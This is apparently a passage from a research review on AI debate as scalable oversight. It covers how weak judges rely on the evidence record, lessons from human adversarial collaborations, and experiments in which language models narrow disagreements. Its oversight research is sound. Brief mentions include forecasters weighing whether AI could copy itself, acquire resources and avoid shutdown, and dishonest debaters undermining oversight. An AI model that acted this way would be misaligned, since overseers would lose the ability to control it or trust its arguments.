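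In a variant of the tutoring case, the twenty pupils who left were as strong as the eighty who stayed. Both groups averaged 60 points on an earlier test, so the defender rightly wins the argument about dropouts. The judge then settles the other disputed premise by ruling that the question concerns only marks on the final test. But the comparison group had averaged only 55 on the earlier test, and neither debater challenges the analysis's claim that it was similar to the tutored group.

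| | Earlier test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored pupils who stayed | 60 | 65 |
| Comparison group | 55 | 60 |

The gap was five points both before and after the tutoring, so these averages give no evidence that the programme raised scores. A judge who can see the table can find this by subtracting, but one who has only the sentence "the two groups had similar scores beforehand" will approve the analysis, despite ruling correctly on everything the debaters argued about.

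Removing the agreed facts can also make the disputed claim hard to understand. If the judge learns only that the leavers averaged 60 on an earlier test, the judge can't tell whether 60 was high or low without the other pupils' marks, or see why the leavers matter without the final results.

Marking helps only if the judge looks at the evidence and is free to act on it. In one set-up, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to decide only from an assigned prior belief and the debaters' arguments, without using their general knowledge. This rule makes sense in an experiment on how judges change their minds, but in a debate with stipulations it would stop a judge from using its general knowledge to reject a false premise that the debaters had agreed on.

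### How much of the record an AI judge needs

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how well language models find errors with and without the underlying material. The study had no debaters, but a judge without the source is in much the same position as one who sees a stipulation without its evidence. In one case, an AI assistant read three passages and replied that it couldn't use them to work out the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

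Kumar and colleagues also tested judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They averaged each judge's accuracy on the two kinds of claim, so guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Without the document, the most expensive model scored within about two points of the cheapest, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much. Replacing a weak judge with a somewhat better one therefore probably won't make up for missing evidence.

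Supporters of removal can reply that a full record would overwhelm a weak judge, and there is some evidence for this. When the judge checked summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised its score only from 68.9% to 70.0%. But in a separate question-answering test, placing the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by only two to five percentage points.

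A shorter record may solve most of the problem. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, or 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, although false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. For the tutoring analysis, three lines of evidence for each premise would make thirty lines, short enough for almost any judge. The extracts need to cover the agreed premises too. If the debaters choose only the lines nearest to the dispute about dropouts, the judge will see the leavers' marks but not the comparison group's 55.

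Extracts also seem safer than paraphrases. When a judge first restated a long source, its score fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. The drop was larger when a judge checking one summary of a news article was also given a different, correct summary. It scored 76.9% with the article alone and 61.8% with both, because it began to reject true sentences that the correct summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, adding that answer helped. An agreed sentence might similarly distract a judge from the evidence next to it, so it should at least cite that evidence. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) must do something similar by giving the source's web address for every passage they highlight.

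These results are only a rough guide to debate. The test with 11% of the source was run once, with one judge model, and another language model decided whether the judge's complaints matched the real errors. The scores on the 1,100 claims are more reliable because they did not depend on this matching.

Elasky and colleagues provide some support for keeping the argument itself narrow. They found that judges who could solve few of the visual puzzles alone could still check a solution well when the transcript gave them something definite to verify. But those judges always had the puzzle in front of them, so the finding doesn't support removing the record.

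### An experiment that would decide between the designs

To compare the two designs, researchers could give judges the same arguments about the disputed premise, with the evidence for the agreed premises either visible or removed. In some cases, they would plant a false agreed premise that the judge could detect only by comparing it with other parts of the record. They should report accuracy separately for cases with and without a planted error, because an overall average would depend on how many errors they planted.

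Suppose that when every agreed premise is true, judges are right 85% of the time with removal and 80% with marking. When one is false, they are right 40% of the time with marking and never with removal. If all mistakes are equally bad, removal is better only when fewer than one in nine lists of stipulations contain a false premise. The eight agreed premises in the tutoring case, each 95% likely to be true, had about a one in three chance of including a false one, so marking would be clearly better. If each were 99% likely to be true, that chance would be only about 8%, and removal would be slightly better. The researchers should also vary the length of the record, since removal ought to help more with a thousand pages than with thirty lines.

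## Adversarial collaboration between researchers who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists on opposite sides of a dispute plan a study together to find out which of them is right. They agree on the procedure and tests beforehand and publish jointly. When lawyers agree on a fact, the court can usually do without the evidence for it. Scientists can't settle a question about the world by agreeing on the answer, because other researchers would still ask to see the evidence. Some adversarial collaborations have resolved a dispute, while others have left it almost unchanged.

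### The goal-setting dispute and Kahneman's procedure

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two psychologists who study motivation at work, disagreed in the 1980s about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Latham thought taking part made no substantial difference, while Erez thought people performed better when they accepted a goal after a group discussion. According to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from a society of organisational psychologists, both had earlier experiments that supported their views. They reviewed each other's studies and then designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

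Their 1988 article traced much of the conflict between Latham and Erez to how each had assigned goals to people who had no say in them. Both called this assigning goals, but Latham had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez had simply told people what to do. With an explanation, assigned goals worked about as well as goals that people had helped to set.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later developed a fuller procedure. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented it as a new method, and an *Erratum* (2001) four months later acknowledged Locke's message that the method, "though good, is not new". Their suggestions amount to five steps:

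1. The opponents do joint research under an agreed protocol instead of writing critiques of each other.
2. They design a first study together. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret results that go against its theory.
3. An arbiter whom both trust writes these predictions down, settles quarrels over the design, and collects and controls the data.
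4. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment.
5. They publish one article together. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter limits its length. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The second step resembles double crux, except that the arbiter keeps a record, so a scientist who dislikes the result can't claim to have expected it all along.

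### Hertwig, Kahneman and the word "and"

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

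Ralph Hertwig suspected that in some later versions of the test, people had misunderstood the word "and". "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean people who are both, or the two groups added together, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues. People who read it the second way would be right to give a higher number.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to ask people how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Different groups judged different descriptions, and the two men would count it as the error if the average estimate was higher for the combined description than for "bank tellers". Both predicted that the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the error. They disagreed about "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which only Hertwig expected to remove it. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the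 data.

In the first experiment, each person also judged one unrelated item, the number of high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment without the extra item, and Kahneman proposed a third with five extra items. The groups averaged about 108, 96 and 40 people in the three experiments, respectively.

| Description | One extra item | No extra item | Five extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
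| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Combined, with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman was right about the wording "and are" in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig was right in the second. Each man's follow-up supported his own view. A parallel story about a man named James produced no error in the first experiment, whatever the wording.

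The last row is the most relevant to whether agreed premises should be stipulated. Hertwig and Kahneman had agreed that the wording "who are" would remove the error, but in the first experiment it didn't. If they had stipulated this point to save time, they wouldn't have found out that they were both wrong.

Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation. The second surprised him completely, and he suggested that people who judge one item alone think more carefully. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity seemed to matter less in the first and third experiments, but thought it too early to rule it out. Mellers and colleagues still considered the project a success, because they measured success by surprising results and new hypotheses, not by agreement.

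In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They too found the error with Linda but not with James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, but the evidence now favours Kahneman on the point that started the quarrel.

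### Two findings about income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. They analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. His 33,391 participants had rated their feelings on a continuous scale when their phones prompted them, about 1.7 million times in all.

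*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman settled the conflict, with Mellers as facilitator. They began with premises both could accept: both studies had tried to measure the same thing, Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive, and the steady rise in average happiness and the levelling off were both real. The two patterns seem to contradict each other, so they had to ask how the same data could contain both. They guessed that happiness levels off only for an unhappy minority.

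They checked this with Killingsworth's existing data, expecting the change to come at about $100,000 after adjusting for inflation. They compared people at the same happiness percentile in each income group, rather than group averages. Among people happier than only 15% of their income group, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000. Above $100,000 it was 0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed (1.33 and 1.21), and at the 85th it became steeper. The flattening among the least happy people and the steeper rise among the happiest had offset each other in the average.

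Both sides had made a mistake. Most people scored nearly perfectly on Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions, so the questions distinguished miserable people from the rest but not contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages. All the effects are small. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

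Of the cases here, this one most supports agreeing on premises first. By accepting each other's findings, the two men turned a quarrel over whose study was wrong into a question they could answer. But they didn't treat the premises as binding. They had agreed that levelling off was a robust feature of emotional well-being, and it turned out to be a feature of unhappiness. A rule against denying stipulated premises as originally worded would have prevented them from correcting that error.

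There are other reasons not to expect this result often. Killingsworth and colleagues say they benefited from luck and reached the correct hypothesis through flawed reasoning. Deaton took no part, and the article warns readers not to assume he endorses it.

### Two theories of consciousness

A larger project tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and its proponents think consciousness arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role.

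Proponents of both theories joined a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium. They agreed on opposing predictions, on what would count as passing or failing, and on what each result would mean. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Neutral teams then collected and analysed all the data.

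*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

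| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer read what the person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded only to the appearance |
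| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The missing prefrontal response was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, but the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere, so weak equipment is unlikely to explain its absence. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. An exploratory check using a second measure of connectivity gave results more favorable to workspace theory. But only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas that mattered for integrated information theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so that theory's proponents can reasonably object to the comparison.

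In the article's "three-voice" discussion, the neutral researchers assess the results and each camp then gives its own interpretation. The neutral researchers declined to pick a winner and asked readers to "weigh the evidence themselves". Workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026).

Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that a theory could survive the experiment if a theorist revised where it places consciousness in the brain and kept its mathematical or computational core. The experiment tested the location because the core is hard to test directly. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from another collaboration on consciousness, describes a related problem. Every theory has to predict something about the chosen experiment, so the group may compromise on a test that is peripheral to the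 theories.

Debaters could make the same compromise. In the tutoring case, both sides might agree to check the attendance register because both can predict what it contains. They would then learn nothing about whether the weakest pupils had left.

More tests of the two theories are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice that could supply the single-neuron recordings the human study lacked.

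### Sceptical and concerned forecasters on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to try to resolve their disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which no experiment can settle soon. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

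For eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
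| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

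The best crux for bringing the sceptical and concerned groups closer together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

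Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They differed over how quickly it would surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. This is close to what Fogelin called deep disagreement, although many sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high.

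One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This makes sense for people who think independently, because a colleague's change of mind probably reflects new evidence, but it would be much less informative among copies of one language model.

### What participants say afterwards

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider".

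Their answers support the criticism that losers reinterpret the results. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that an opponent hadn't moved far enough. These answers can't all be accurate if the projects had clear winners. Isch and colleagues reply that many theories in social science hold only in some circumstances, so both sides may be partly right. This fits the Linda experiments, the income study and a recent project on politics by Bowes and co-authors (2025). That project, with 6,181 participants, tested rival views on whether ideology makes people slow to update their beliefs on evidence, and an earlier version of the article had "The Answer Depends on the Question" in its title. The reply is less help to a judge in the tutoring case, because the pupils who left either were weaker than the others or were not.

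Isch and colleagues also recommend writing down beliefs, methods and their implications before the study, so that people find it harder to cling to a failed theory. The consciousness researchers did this thoroughly, but the two camps still wrote separate interpretations. Outsiders could see which predictions had failed, though, so the written record may do more to help readers than to change the participants' minds.

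Another criticism is that willing participants are unusual. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody from a collapsed project replied. They acknowledge that this probably makes the method look better than it is, and that scientists who suspect their theory is weak may avoid such projects. They suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when its leaders refuse. Clark and Tetlock also advocate the method, and both worked on the politics project, whose authors were among the people Isch and colleagues contacted.

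Another drawback is that most respondents found these collaborations harder than their usual work, largely because the two sides argued at length about definitions and methods. Defenders reply that this early effort can save time in peer review and in quarrels after publication. Most respondents rated the finished work above their other research, nobody rated it lower, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Isch and colleagues recommend the method only for selected disputes in which the disagreement is genuine and well defined.

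### Shared premises, tests and arbiters

No one has compared these projects with versions that leave out the shared premises, the joint test or the arbiter. The cases suggest that having a test that produces a result matters most. The AI-risk participants had agreed definitions, moderators and weeks of discussion, but the events they identified as cruxes were years away, and their views barely changed. Killingsworth and Kahneman could check their idea against existing data, and resolved their dispute. The subjects differ so much that this comparison is only suggestive. The consciousness project also shows that opponents can agree on a test, see the result and still disagree.

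Shared premises helped when they raised a new question, as in the income study. They helped little in the AI-risk project, where both groups expected very capable AI but drew different conclusions from it. Arbiters seem to matter mainly for finishing the work fairly. The arbiters Isch and colleagues questioned had paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads, and pressed busy people to meet deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. In the income study, Killingsworth did the analysis himself, so an arbiter doesn't always need strict control of the data.

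Language models can do some of the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models analysed a published dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They extracted the competing claims, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted experiments. Human researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, and after seeing the results the two camps became closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it shows that models can do this work but not that they do it better than people. It also suggests that a third party could draw up the list of premises in an AI debate.

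### Agreed tests in an AI debate

Debaters could likewise commit in advance to what a result would mean. In the tutoring case, the judge could withhold the pupils' earlier marks until both sides had said which marks would settle the dispute over dropouts. Since a fifth of the tutored pupils left, the tutored group's average rises by a fifth of the difference between those who stayed and those who left. If the leavers were 25 points weaker, their departure would account for the whole five-point gain. If they were 5 points weaker, it would account for only one point. The defender could therefore promise to give up the analysis if the difference was 25 points or more, and the attacker to drop the objection if it was 5 or less. Between those values, the dispute would remain open. The calculation assumes that the earlier marks are a good guide to how the leavers would have done on the final test.

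This is easier for AI systems than for scientists in one respect. A scientist can't forget data they have seen, but the judge can ask a copy of the debater that has never read the file. The Linda experiments also suggest testing a few premises that both debaters accept, for instance by comparing a sample of the recorded marks with the exam papers. Such checks matter more for two copies of one model than they did for Hertwig and Kahneman, who shared a mistaken prediction despite years on opposite sides.

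Scientists can also leave a question open. The consciousness researchers published three interpretations and let their readers decide, many of whom are specialists who can judge for themselves. A weak judge who gets two conflicting interpretations of the same marks faces the same problem as at the start of the debate. Mellers could settle disputes over the design of the Linda experiments because she had knowledge of the field that a weak judge by definition lacks.

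The largest difference is that scientists can collect new evidence, while most AI debates use a fixed record. The income study shows that a fixed record can contain an answer nobody has looked for. But if the school never kept the earlier marks, the debaters can only tell the judge that they are missing, whereas researchers could run the programme again and record them.

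## Tests on language models that narrow their disagreement

Language models often abandon their positions within a few turns, unlike scientists in adversarial collaborations, who seldom do. When Jiang and colleagues asked pairs of models to work through a disagreement together, each pair ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases. Their experiment is one of several from 2025 and 2026 in which models narrow a dispute before anyone decides it. These are the closest tests so far of the proposal to settle agreed premises first, although none makes agreed premises binding before the argument starts.

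### Experts who may switch answers

Jiang and colleagues call their method Disagreement Resolution. It has five steps:

1. Two expert models answer the same multiple-choice question separately and give their reasoning.
2. Each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every concrete conflict between them, and notes who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
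4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, up to five times.
5. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads both final answers, with the reasoning behind them, and picks an answer.

The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard general test). The study kept 620 questions on which the experts had disagreed without being told to and one of them was right. The two pairs of experts were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

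The comparison methods were debate and double consultancy. In debate, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds. Carro and colleagues had a similar rule and explicitly told their debaters that they could not concede. In double consultancy, each expert wrote five arguments without seeing the other's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three question sets and the two judges.

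| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. But debate did unusually badly here. Judges scored 49.2% under debate, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two experts' answers, since one expert was always right. Double consultancy is a better baseline, and it beat Disagreement Resolution with the first pair of experts but lost clearly with the second.

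Always taking the stronger expert's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time without any discussion, and only the second pair improved on that by talking. But a user can't always tell which expert is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples in which each expert was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, accuracy was then 58.8% with Disagreement Resolution and 42.4% with debate. The 58.8% figure is the study's best evidence that discussion helps, since trusting either expert would have given about 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the first pair's discussions led to a right verdict only 34–36% of the time, so they did more harm than good.

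### Consensus instead of a crux

Under the proposed procedure, the judge would rule on a narrow dispute left after the debaters had settled everything else. The judges in this study almost never had such a dispute to rule on. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 619 of the 620 discussions finished, and the experts still disagreed at the end of only 12. They agreed in the other 607, and the judge accepted their answer in all but two of those.

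The accuracy of Disagreement Resolution therefore mostly measures how often the experts converged on the right answer, and it does not show how often they agreed on a wrong one. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the verdict was right in 390 cases and wrong in 229. In at least 215 of those 229 cases, the judge approved a wrong answer that both experts had accepted, even assuming that it got all 12 open disputes wrong and erred both times it rejected a consensus. One expert had started with the right answer to every question, so in more than a third of all cases an expert gave up the right answer.

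One of the study's worked examples shows that a change of answer can mean little. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and then to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7, which Claude Sonnet 4 found. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. After reading each other's reasoning, the two models swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, while Claude kept that answer because it had noticed that GPT-4o's calculation used only three numbers. GPT-4o rated its confidence as high on all three turns. If it had kept its answer on the first turn, the models would have agreed on 6 and stopped.

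The crux in this example is whether the sum must use all four numbers, which even a weak judge can settle by reading the rules and counting. In an ordinary debate on the same puzzle, Claude pointed out the missing number, GPT-4o couldn't concede, and the judge picked 3/7. Disagreement Resolution makes it harder for a judge to settle the crux because the judge's prompt leaves out the experts' lists of conflicts, though a designer could add one. To extract cruxes, Reber and colleagues had a model script three or four exchanges between two forecasters and then write each disputed fact as a neutral question, a form a judge could use.

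Other methods also produce high rates of agreement. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), about 90% of two-model debates that began in disagreement on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, ended in agreement. Models seem to converge easily under various rules, so a designer who wants a dispute to reach the judge probably has to keep them from agreeing.

The strength of the judge mattered too. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This makes sense if judges accept almost any consensus, because a stronger judge then has little opportunity to use its ability, while a debate leaves the choice to the judge.

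Jiang and colleagues also prove that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They measure miscalibration as the average squared difference between an expert's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If this average is at most β for both experts, they agree on the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, so the theorem guarantees nothing once β reaches 1/8. A low β is also hard to reach in this study, which treats "high" confidence as 0.75. Even if both experts were always right and always highly confident, β would be (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, and the guaranteed probability would be only 50%. The measured averages were 0.07–0.14 on turns when the experts chose the right answer and 0.41–0.55 when they chose the wrong one. The theorem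 is a reason to care about calibration, but it can't explain the accuracies in the experiment.

All of this assumes that the experts cooperate. According to the study, a dishonest expert would threaten both Disagreement Resolution and debate. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% when experts were instructed to seek agreement or to resist it, but neither instruction assigned an expert a wrong answer to defend. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) does assign answers to its debaters, but it also instructs them to adopt valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion. A debater assigned the wrong answer therefore cannot fully follow both instructions.

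Disagreement Resolution doesn't bind the experts to what they have accepted either. They rewrite their reasoning at every turn and may take back anything they accepted on the previous turn. This setup tests whether cooperative models converge on the truth, not whether a judge benefits when competing models stipulate premises.

### Debating only the earliest conflict

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, tested a method that does make some claims binding. Localized Multi-Agent Debate is for questions that need several facts in sequence, and the model receives passages or facts to work from. It proceeds as follows:

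1. Three copies of one model solve the question separately, and the model splits each solution into an ordered list of claims.
2. If the answers differ, the model finds the earliest conflict between the lists.
3. The copies debate that conflict. Each works from its own claims up to that point and ignores everything after it.
4. The model proposes a replacement claim and supports it with quotations.
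5. A check admits the claim to a shared record if it keeps to what the question asks about and every quotation appears word for word in the source material.
6. The copies write new solutions that start from the record, and look for the next conflict. If the check rejects the claim, the process ends and the majority answer wins.

Once a claim is in the record, no copy may reopen it. The method is like the referee's search for the first step where two computers diverge, except that a model finds the step by reading.

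One question asks for the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, the 2nd Earl of Arran. All three copies correctly identified the earl's father and his grandfather, Sir Arthur Gore, the 2nd Baronet. But two of them continued up the family tree and answered with the 1st Baronet, so a vote would have chosen the wrong man. Since the copies agreed about everybody's parents, they had to discuss only the final step, and both mistaken copies corrected it after one round. The new claim passed the check, and all three copies answered correctly on the next pass.

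Across ten models and four question sets, the method outperformed the best of five alternatives, which included voting and ordinary debate among copies, in 36 of 40 comparisons. Its average gain across the question sets ranged from 1.30 to 6.50 points, depending on the model. The gains were most consistent on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four steps. Larger models tended to gain less. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, the model with 7 billion parameters gained 5.05 points, while the one with 32 billion gained 1.90.

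It isn't clear which part of the method improved the results, because Gao and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the record but debated whole solutions, or one that narrowed the debate but kept no record. They also didn't equalise the number of model calls. Ordinary debate used nine per question, while the localised version could go through ten cycles with several calls in each.

The study reports "judge accuracy", but its judge was a model that was given the correct answer and checked each final answer against it. The study did not include a weak overseer, who would need the debaters' help and would not have the correct answer.

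In a second example, the copies had to say where the rock band Buck-Tick "hail from". One answered Fujioka, in the Japanese prefecture of Gunma, and the other two answered Japan. The passage supports both, so the dispute was about how specific an answer the question called for. The copies chose the town, recorded it, and happened to match the answer key. Under the rule that courts apply to questions of law, debaters would have had to leave this choice to the judge, because it depends on what the question means.

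### Evidence before commitment

Gao and colleagues tested the check on new claims separately, and this result is the most relevant to binding agreements. They reran the questions on which the check had rejected a claim, using two looser policies.

| What a claim needs to enter the record | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right subject and relation, and quoted evidence | 55.98% |
| An explicit statement only | 49.42% |
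| Nothing | 48.42% |

Because a rejection ends the process, every answer in the first row came from a majority vote. The copies therefore did better when they ignored an unsupported claim and voted than when they committed to the claim and built on it. The strictest and loosest policies differed by 11–12 points on two of the question sets and 3–4 points on the other two. Requiring an explicit statement gained only one point on average, so stating an agreement clearly doesn't seem to make it much safer.

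A stipulation procedure could easily include a similar check, requiring one debater to quote the line of the record that supports each premise they both accept. In the tutoring case, this would catch the debaters accepting the marking if nothing in the file shows who marked the papers. It might not catch the ambiguous second premise, because a debater could accurately quote the school's statement that the groups had similar scores beforehand, even though that is true only of the hundred pupils picked by the lottery.

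The experiment compared ways of admitting claims to the record, but in every version a claim was final once admitted. The results therefore don't show whether it helps to forbid copies to reopen a claim, or whether they would do better if they could withdraw one after finding a fault in it.

### Separate checkers for disputed claims

Another way to narrow a dispute is to send the conflicting claims to a separate checker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, sampled three solutions from a small model and matched claims about the same quantity, person or relation. Where claims conflicted, they sent up to three disputes to a larger model, which saw both claims and their context but not the final answers. If the larger model refuted a claim that the majority answer depended on, the small model wrote one new answer. Otherwise the majority answer stood.

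Average accuracy on five sets of questions about mathematics, logic and medicine was only 0.65 points higher than with the vote for one small model and 0.41 points higher for another. Few disputes made any difference to the answer. With the first model, the checker examined 3,869 disputes and clearly favoured one side in 1,241, but these led to a new attempt on only 173 questions. That changed 119 answers, including 63 from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. Most conflicts between claims are evidently not cruxes, so a procedure that only lists disputed premises will give the judge many unimportant ones.

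The method is meant to pick out the important disputes by tracing which claims support the majority answer. A small control experiment gives little reason to think this works. On 160 questions, the full method got 118 right and plain voting got 116. A version that ignored the links between claims got 117. Another version kept the links but acted on refuted claims even if the majority answer didn't depend on them, and got 119.

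*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a checker should follow a set form. Small models attempted many mathematics problems four times each. When the answers differed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer. Under the structured form, before giving a verdict, the checker had to quote the facts that each solution relied on, mark whether the solution used them correctly, and find the first step at which the solutions diverged. Under the free form, it reasoned as it liked and named the best solution. The table shows the percentage of right answers on three sets of problems, from easiest to hardest.

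| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own solutions, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Much larger model checks them, structured form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Much larger model checks them, free form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |

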